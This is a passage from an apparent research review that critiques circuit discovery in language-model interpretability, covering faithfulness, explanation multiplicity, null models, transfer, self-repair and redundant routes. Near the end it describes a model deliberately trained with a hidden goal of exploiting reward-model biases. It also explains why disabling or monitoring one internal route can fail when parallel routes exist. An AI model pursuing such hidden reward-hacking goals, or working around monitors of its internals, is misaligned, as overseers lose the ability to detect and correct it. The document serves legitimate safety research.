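The synthetic circuits passed every test, so it is possible to pass them all. None of the discovered circuits preserved the behaviour by this standard. Shi and colleagues report that the IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The induction circuit did worst on this test but best on the others. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

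Two of the passes are doubtful. Shi and colleagues say in the main text that the docstring circuit is minimal, but in an appendix they say that only the induction and Tracr circuits are, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from the padding. The induction circuit's pass on localisation is weak evidence because its dataset had only 40 text sequences. A circuit passes that test if the data reveal no remaining relationship, which is easier when there are few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test would miss a real failure.

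Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, in which a circuit only had to be more faithful than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's size. Even random circuits that large are easy to outperform, because they would almost always lack something important. If a random circuit included each edge with a probability of 90%, its chance of including all of a particular 200 edges would be less than one in a billion. Still, the analysts had clearly found edges that matter, and Shi and colleagues describe the circuits as "far from being random subnetworks".

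Settings affected these results too. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, which makes little sense if damage is supposed to measure importance. This happened when the knocked-out activations were replaced with resampled values, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues also kept each circuit's original experimental setup, so other settings might change which circuits pass.

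### Fifteen thousand combinations of settings

Most of these comparisons change one or two settings at a time, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, changed seven together. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document those systems' general logic. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst, using the same tool, would report something incompatible.

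Mahale fixed the plan in advance and used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and the software that Miller and colleagues had released. The plan combined seven search objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

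A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file. Each statement names the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two combinations of settings picked at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1% of results, was that the behaviour is distributed and lies in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if it holds for a large majority of defensible settings, at least 80%, and the most common statement falls far short of that.

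Analysts would still often disagree if they standardized only one setting. The rate of disagreement would be 59.4% if they all used the same metric and 70.1% if they all used the same ablation method. Using the same random seed would make almost no difference to the rate.

The headline figures exaggerate the disagreement, however, because the circuits range in size from 10 edges to 10,000. Edge overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. Given the sizes Mahale lists, about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 4%, whichever edges they contained. The median of 4% is therefore largely due to circuit size. Mahale does not report the overlap between circuits of equal size.

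Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. All circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement, and judging by the counts, it was the one about early layers. They account for most of the results behind that statement. Mahale recognises that size distorts the pooled figures, and reports that the rate of disagreement falls to 27.1% when size is left out of the statement and only circuits of equal size are compared. This figure is more informative than the pooled one, and it is still high for anyone who hopes to rely on a single analysis.

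Circuit size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. At equal size, statements about the discovered circuits were inconsistent 27.5% of the time, against 42.3% for random ones. When all sizes were pooled, statements about random circuits were more consistent, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component of the model and so always gets the same description. The search finds something real about the model, but analysts with different settings will often describe it differently.

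The rule that produces the statements is open to dispute. Moving the boundaries between size classes changes the 73.2% only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. A more basic problem is that each statement contains so little information. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described runs from duplicate token heads in layer 0 to name movers in layers 9 and 10, so one analyst could reasonably call it early and another late. Mahale treats the two statements as contradictory, but they might describe two ends of one circuit. However, Mahale's circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance, which is some evidence against their being versions of a single mechanism.

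Losing more than half of the combinations matters because the losses were so uneven. Almost every combination survived under comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops without the circuit, while 78% failed under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs on its own. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

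### Comparison with a network that has learned nothing

Shi and colleagues compared circuits with random parts of a trained model, as did Mahale. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a different comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched the photographs by chance.

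The paper argues that interpretability has its own equivalents of the dead salmon in which an fMRI study found apparent brain activity. It cites studies in which several kinds of method, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the entire analysis on null models, which resemble the real network but cannot contain the mechanism in question. If *k* out of *B* null models give a result at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

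(*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 null models gives a result as strong as the trained model's, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The test can therefore require little compute. The choice of null model determines what the test shows. If all weights are random, it shows whether the architecture alone could produce the result. If the null model keeps the trained codes for individual tokens and randomises only the later layers, the test shows whether those layers add anything.

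The paper's own experiments test probes rather than circuits. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes detected whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none of these results could be distinguished from those for 100 randomised copies of BERT. Comparison with randomised models doesn't always overturn a finding, though. Probes for the locations of places did clearly better on the last layers of the trained Pythia-160m than on randomised versions of it.

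For circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the work of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing practice. However, they drew their random circuits from the trained model, so they tested whether a circuit is better than an arbitrary one. They did not test whether the same search would find an equally convincing circuit in a network that never learned the task. That test would take some thought to design, because a random network has not learned to prefer "Mary" to "John". Analysts would probably have to measure how well a circuit reproduces whatever the random network does.

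Beating a null model rules out only this kind of false positive, since several incompatible explanations might all beat the same null model. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption could reasonably apply to some circuit analyses, but only if they present their circuits as hypotheses.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers often test a new method by checking whether it recovers a published circuit, as Conmy and colleagues did with ACDC. The evaluation of later tools therefore depends on the first analysts' settings and judgements. If half of the edges in the greater-than circuit are unnecessary, a search method that correctly leaves them out will score lower for doing so.

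The same difficulty affects descriptions of what components do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran its own experiments on the components of six published circuits and described each component's role. A second model checked whether these descriptions matched the published ones. The system seemed competitive with the human experts, but some of the mismatches came from problems with the published descriptions.

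Earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 samples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for the IOI prompts it came from, but a reader would naturally take it to describe the head in general. Several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box also did not consistently do what their published descriptions say.

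Agreement with the published account can also mislead, because the system may have recalled or guessed the answer rather than worked it out. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed heads and their roles from memory. For the box task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Memory doesn't fully explain the system's results, though, because its accuracy on IOI fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than about 70% of the experimental results it received.

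Haklay and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't require a known correct answer, and the published work did fairly well on it. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used such swaps to score, from −1 to 1, how well a grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The experts' grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The experts' groupings also beat random ones on the other four circuits tested, although one scored only 0.02. The classes in the IOI circuit therefore reflect real similarities between heads, but the swaps don't test whether the analysts described the heads' jobs correctly.

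## Whether a circuit holds beyond its prompts and is specific to its task

Even when analysts agree on every setting, a faithfulness score measures a circuit only on the prompts they tested. The circuit may not account for the behaviour on other prompts. It may also not be specific to that behaviour, since the model might depend on the same parts for everything it does.

### What one template can hide

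A good average can hide failures on individual prompts, as the IOI circuit's uneven scores showed. Suppose the full model has the same logit difference on every prompt, and a circuit recovers all of it on 90% of the prompts but scores −30% on the rest. Its average is 87%, the same as the IOI circuit's, yet it gives the wrong name a higher logit on one prompt in ten.

A template can also hide failures by leaving inputs out. In the standard IOI prompts, the name that occurs once is always the name of the person who isn't the giver. A model could answer by picking the name that occurs once or by picking the person who isn't the giver, and no score on these prompts would show which rule it uses.

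In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring differed most from the full model in their output. The IOI and docstring circuits diverged badly even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. The test was hard because it used resampled activations and compared the probabilities of all possible next words, while the original IOI analysis compared only two names. A search for the worst cases also doesn't show how common they are, but anyone relying on a circuit for safety would need to know that they exist.

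Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested the IOI circuit on prompts in which both names occur twice. The three-step procedure attributed to the circuit should fail on these prompts, because it discards every repeated name and so has no name left to output, but the circuit still did well. When they searched for the circuit that the model uses on the new prompts, they found all the original heads, with some additional input edges.

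The circuit succeeds partly because of how analysts isolate it. They keep its duplicate-detecting heads active at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary", so the circuit never detects that "Mary" is repeated too. The full model has no such restriction, and Wang and colleagues had found that a second "Mary" causes it to make more mistakes. Because the circuit avoids these mistakes, it is not a faithful account of the model. The experiment therefore supports the list of heads more than it supports the procedure they are supposed to carry out.

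### Circuits for variants of one task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) tested transfer more systematically. The researchers changed the prompts for four familiar tasks in three ways. They made some prompts more complex, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence. They changed the syntax of others and the vocabulary of a third group, replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". They then used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants.

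The clearest failure involved entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one of the boxes contains. The researchers used lists of eight objects and changed only which object the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the second object scored 111% on such questions but only 33% on questions about the eighth. The model itself answered both kinds of question well, with accuracy above 96% at each of the three list positions reported. The researchers suggest that the model retrieves an object partly by its place in the list. If so, this circuit explains only retrieval from near the beginning of a list.

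Transfer often worked much better than this. The largest drop was 79 percentage points, but for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, changing the wording or the number of operands never caused a drop of more than 7 points. Some of the failures are also weaker evidence of poor transfer than they seem. A GPT-2 small circuit for two-person IOI fell from 73% to 42% on the three-person version, but the model gets only 61% of the three-person prompts right, so a circuit has less behaviour to reproduce. In the passive variant, "John was given drink by", the missing name belongs to the giver, so the task is no longer to identify an indirect object.

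The edge overlap between circuits for different variants of a task averaged between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the type of change. The researchers call this low, but the fraction of edges the circuits share is higher than the index value. Two circuits of equal size share 46% of their edges at an overlap of 0.30, and 80% at 0.66. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would have only about 5% in common. The variants clearly share much of their circuitry, which is compatible with the finding by Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues that the same heads reappear with different connections.

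Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit transfers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for the same kind of sum in words had an overlap of only 0.35, yet performance fell by at most 7 points in the transfer. For the eight list positions in Qwen2.5-7B, every pair of circuits had an overlap of at least 0.41, yet the worst failure occurred there. A few missing edges may matter more than many shared ones, or different edges may serve the same function. Finding out whether a circuit generalises therefore requires running it on the new prompts.

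A circuit can also score well on a varied set of prompts without describing a single mechanism. The researchers showed this by mixing entity binding with addition. A circuit found on entity binding alone scored 5.8% on addition. When they replaced a tenth of the entity-binding prompts with additions and searched again, the new circuit scored 87.1% on addition. With equal numbers of both, one circuit scored 89.8% on addition and 85.1% on entity binding. Analysts would not mistake this circuit for a single mechanism, because they know two tasks were mixed. But if a single task involved two mechanisms, the same search would merge them, and analysts could not tell from the high score.

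The circuit found on entity binding alone failed on addition until it included about 20% of the model's edges. A large enough circuit will work on almost any task, so a claim that a circuit generalises means little unless the analyst also reports its size.

### Letting the model group the prompts

As a remedy, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes scoring every edge separately for each prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. In GPT-2 small, this method sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, none of which combined the two tasks. It also separated the ordinary, three-person and lettered versions of IOI. With 5% of the edges, the resulting circuits scored 86%, compared with 64% for a single circuit.

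That comparison favours the new method. For each test prompt, the researchers counted only the highest score among the seven circuits, but someone with a new prompt wouldn't know which circuit to use. Taking the highest score also rewards circuits that overshoot the full model. Even circuits from random groups of prompts did much better than the single circuit when scored this way. The groups are better evidence, because each circuit from the new method worked on one set of prompts and scored near zero on the others, while circuits from random groups showed no such pattern. The researchers leave open whether the groups correspond to different mechanisms.

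Franco, Tassis and colleagues reached a similar view of IOI in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They traced circuits for individual prompts, found more than one circuit for the task, and proposed describing each family of similar prompts by a representative circuit. An analyst can check this narrower claim, but someone must then work out what the prompts in a family have in common. A description such as "the circuit for IOI when the recipient comes first" may be useful, but if no one can describe a family in words, readers would be unsure when the explanation applies.

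### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (May 2026) propose two further criteria for circuits. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific if it differs meaningfully from the circuits for unrelated tasks. They measured both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions.

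For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10%, which gives an example's circuit Cᵢ. The task's circuit S contains every part that appears in at least half of these. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To measure specificity, they set the parts of a circuit to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell on 200 new examples. For task A,

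specificity gap = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowered it by 65 on average, the gap would be 5 points. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task about as much as ablating other tasks' circuits does on average.

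They did all this first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then with single MLP neurons. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP (relevance patching). RelP replaces the gradient in this kind of estimate with a different signal passed back through the layers.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
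| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are therefore consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but not consistent. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The gap for heads and blocks is near zero partly because there are so few MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and blocks, so an example's circuit contains about 23. EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, of which Gemma-2-2B has only 26. Two circuits that each contain most of the same 26 blocks must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks. Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks is also likely to ruin its performance on every task, which would keep the gap small. The pattern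 held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, but the result is stronger evidence about circuits dominated by MLP blocks than about circuits made of heads, like the original IOI circuit.

They also separated the parts shared by two tasks' circuits from those exclusive to one. Ablating the shared parts usually did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive parts typically hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was an exception, since its exclusive parts accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. So even a circuit of heads and blocks can contain parts specific to its task, though in these experiments it rarely did.

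Neuron reuse could be low even if the model solves every example in the same way. A part counts towards reuse only if it appears in at least half of the examples, and a model could follow the same procedure for different sums while using different neurons for different numbers. Reuse was higher for Boolean logic and the colour question, where the examples probably vary less. The few neurons that do recur also matter. In the model with the fewest neurons (229,376), a reuse of 3.9% would correspond to about 900 recurring neurons in a typical example's circuit. Ablating a task's neuron circuit usually damaged that task far more than the others, but ablating the IOI neuron circuit left the model's accuracy on IOI unchanged.

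The search method affected a circuit's contents more than the task did. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. An EAP-IG circuit for addition would therefore typically overlap more with the EAP-IG circuit for a science question than with the RelP circuit for addition. This is partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks. It is still a serious problem for treating such a circuit as a description of how the model does addition, because much of its content depends on the search method.

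Overlap between tasks may, however, arise because the model reuses the same operations. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They interpreted this as evidence that the model uses one algorithm for both. Li and Subramani accept that models may learn general-purpose operations worth studying, but point out that a shared part may also be something every task requires.

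All six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. The MLP blocks were not analysed further. One of the heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. This fits the idea that the circuits share general-purpose components, but three heads in one model are not much evidence. A researcher who ablates a circuit to remove one behaviour should still expect to damage others.

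### Guarantees over a range of inputs

Testing more prompts can expose failures but can't rule them out. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to prove that a circuit agrees with its model on every input in a specified range. Their definition requires that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the range

where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the full network's output and δ is the largest difference the analyst will tolerate. The range consists of all images that differ from a few chosen examples by at most a small amount in every pixel.

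To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network in which both receive the same image. They then use existing verification software to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the software can still prove agreement. For comparison, they also run the same search but check agreement only on the example images.

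| Network's task | Components in the network | Circuit size, ordinary search | Circuit size, proven search | Ordinary circuits that hold over the whole range | Time for proven search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
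| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proven search accepts only circuits that hold over the whole range, so all of its circuits do. Surprisingly, they have at most about three more components on average than those from the ordinary search. The ordinary search took less than a second, but in every network more than half of its circuits failed somewhere very close to the images used to find them.

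Hadad and colleagues apply the same approach to ablation. They can require a circuit to work for every replacement value that the network could produce from a range of inputs, instead of choosing zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this standard. The requirement reduces the dependence on replacement values, but the analyst still has to choose the range and the tolerance.

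The proven circuits get larger as the guarantees cover a wider range of inputs. In the digit network, the published comparison allowed each pixel value to change by 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the average proven circuit grew to 28.75 of the network's 31 neurons. For aircraft taxiing, when the permitted change doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, the average circuit included 7.91 of the 8 filters. A circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little, even though it is safe to rely on. Each circuit in the main comparison also covered only three images and their close surroundings, not the network's whole task.

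These networks are small. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Even with faster software, a proof that covered small numerical changes around a set of IOI prompts would probably not cover the same sentences with a third person added, because changing a word alters the input more than slightly brightening a pixel does.

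## Routes through the model that the analysis leaves out

A circuit can match its model on every input and still omit a route that the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a small model. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1 (A OR B). The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone is enough to produce it.

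### Two components that do the same job

Suppose components A and B both pass on the same input, and an analyst ablates components by setting them to 0. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other still passes the input on. An analyst who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Testing whole circuits gives a different wrong answer. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} always give the right output, so all three are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit excludes {A, B}, the only one that includes everything the model uses, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so a criterion that treats them alike can't choose between them. The looser minimality test that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit doesn't settle the choice either,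 because all three circuits pass it.

Ablating A and B together reveals B's role. With only A ablated, the model still outputs X, but ablating B as well reduces the output to 0. The completeness criterion, which applies the same ablations to the circuit and the full model, would also show that the circuit omits B.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a different intervention that changes only one component, forcing B to 1 while X is 0. The model then outputs 1, but the circuit {A} predicts 0 because it has no working B. The intervention is a form of denoising, since 1 is the value B would have on the other input.

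Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case showed that noising and denoising can give different results when a component needs both of its inputs (AND) or only one (OR). The table below adds a component that sums its inputs. In each row, two components feed a third. The two inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and each entry gives the third component's value before and after the patch.

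| How the inputs combine | Corrupt one | Corrupt both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Sum | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

When inputs are patched one at a time, noising and denoising both reveal the two inputs of a sum. However, noising misses both inputs of an OR, and denoising misses both inputs of an AND.

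Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, point out that most automated searches rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR structures. ACDC keeps only one edge of an OR pair. It removes the first edge it tests, which makes the second essential, so the order of testing decides which route ends up in the circuit. EAP, the simpler forerunner of EAP-IG, scores every edge with the whole model intact, so it should find neither.

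Their remedy is to search by both noising and denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as sums. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, including IOI. Cutting the combined circuits out of the model reduced performance more than cutting out noising-only circuits with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits had captured more of what the model can use. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so checking faithfulness alone would not have revealed this advantage. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on locating mechanisms in models that then undergo further training, also recommends combining the two searches.

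In the IOI circuit, the OR structures that Chen and colleagues found almost always joined heads from the same class, such as several that do the same job, while AND structures usually joined heads from different classes. This pattern is expected if the OR edges are alternative routes. It doesn't show how common such routes are, because the number of edges of each type varied with the search method. The labels are also reliable only if the noising and denoising searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps more edges, some sums will look like ANDs. Sums also contributed considerably more to the output than ANDs or ORs, and either search can find them.

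### Backup heads and the IOI circuit

In the toy model, A and B are both always active. A trained model can also have components that do little until another component fails. Denoising is poorly suited to finding these because it copies a component's activation from a normal run, and the copy has little effect if the component contributed little in that run. To find them, the analyst has to ablate the main route and see which components take over.

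Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the ablated model, they found that other heads had taken over. They added the eight with the strongest direct influence to the circuit.

These eight heads behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Some therefore already behaved in other ways that happened to become useful once the name movers were gone. The count of eight also depends partly on where the analysts cut off their ranking.

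Even with the backups included, the circuit failed the greedy-search test of completeness. In the worst case found, removing the same heads from the circuit and the model left a gap of 3.09 between their logit differences. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the 87% faithfulness score is a coincidence), and it means the odds of "Mary" over "John" differed about 22-fold between the two. The sets of removed heads that produced the large gaps mixed several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. They also ran the search on the naive circuit, which omits the backups. Tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads had easily shown that circuit to be less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Adding the backups fixed the omissions the analysts knew about, but others remained.

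### Self-repair beyond one task

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and ablated one layer at a time.

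"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers are allowed to respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so the total effect should be at least as large. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 led those in layer 20 to contribute much more. When middle layers were ablated, the response of later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

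Those responses took two forms. Later attention layers sometimes compensated for the ablation, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less when an ablation had already reduced it. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, checked whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and defined

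self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on the tokens where they usually contributed most, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the model did better without the head.

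In more recent work on circuits, researchers still treat redundancy as an unresolved problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, suggest it is one reason why repeated searches of the same Pythia model can keep different edges.

### Is the redundancy an artefact of ablation?

Measurements show that self-repair has at least three sources, and only one of them is a second route through the model. This partly supports defenders of circuit analysis, who could argue that self-repair shows how a model reacts to damage and has little to do with how it usually works, since heads are never ablated in normal use.

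One source is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component responds, the change in the right token's logit is

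(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component took over its job.

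Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm contributes around 30%, sometimes as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, and they present the figure as a rough guide. The type of ablation also affects the result. Setting one head in Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the logit of the token it had been supporting, and only LayerNorm could respond to the change. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise analysts to avoid zero ablation or to hold the LayerNorm divisor fixed.

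MLP blocks that push down the preferred answer are another source of self-repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The measured self-repair is 0.7, but the neuron was only offsetting part of the head's effect and provides no other route to the answer. An analysis that omits the neuron is still incomplete, because this offsetting happens in normal runs.

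Only the remaining source, in which another component takes over, gives the model a real alternative. Some evidence suggests that this capacity matters in normal operation. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup name movers copying names on more general text, with nothing ablated. They suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. The name movers come first on the IOI prompts, which would explain why the backups are mostly inactive there. The backups also began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

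This explanation doesn't seem to apply everywhere. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous token heads, perhaps because those functions are so basic that particular heads always perform them. They also accept that more of what they measured may be a side effect of ablation. The amount of self-repair is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a model's normal computation is redundant.

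The defence works better for finding the main parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if 70% of a head's contribution is restored, the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to see. A few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they will often still rank highest after repair reduces their measured effects. Borderline components are more likely to end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, which is what circuit analyses usually use, and the 5% drop on the IOI prompts means repair there was nearly complete.

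### What happens when someone blocks or watches one route

Other parallel routes are active in ordinary runs, even without ablation. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is one example.

Lindsey and colleagues' most relevant case for safety is a version of the model that Anthropic deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, which is to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favours recipes that contain chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent reward-model bias, but on the prompt they traced, the model's recommendation of chocolate ran mainly through routes that did not involve those features. Suppressing the features nevertheless changed the answer.

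These two results are compatible, because the model's answer depends on which option has the highest score. Suppose all the routes together add 6 to the score for chocolate, of which the bias features supply 1.5, and chocolate leads the next option by 1. Suppressing the features puts chocolate behind by 0.5, even though other routes supplied three quarters of its support. On another prompt, where chocolate leads by 3, the same suppression would leave it in front. A successful intervention on one prompt therefore shows that the features matter on that prompt, but not that they are the main cause or that suppressing them would remove the behaviour in general.

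Self-repair is a problem for any plan to make a model safe by finding the circuit for a harmful behaviour and disabling it. Even if self-repair occurs only under ablation, the problem remains, because disabling a circuit is an ablation and the developer would be deploying the ablated model. Whatever compensates for the loss, whether a backup head or a change of scale, would then be part of how the model normally works.

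Monitoring a route can work even when blocking it does not change the behaviour. In the toy model, A is 1 exactly when the output is 1, so an alarm on A would catch every case, even though ablating A has no effect. But this works only because A and B are active on the same inputs. An alarm on the three name movers would detect name copying well on the IOI prompts but miss it in ordinary text where the other heads do the copying. To rely on a monitor, a developer would need evidence that the monitored route is active whenever the behaviour occurs, including on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

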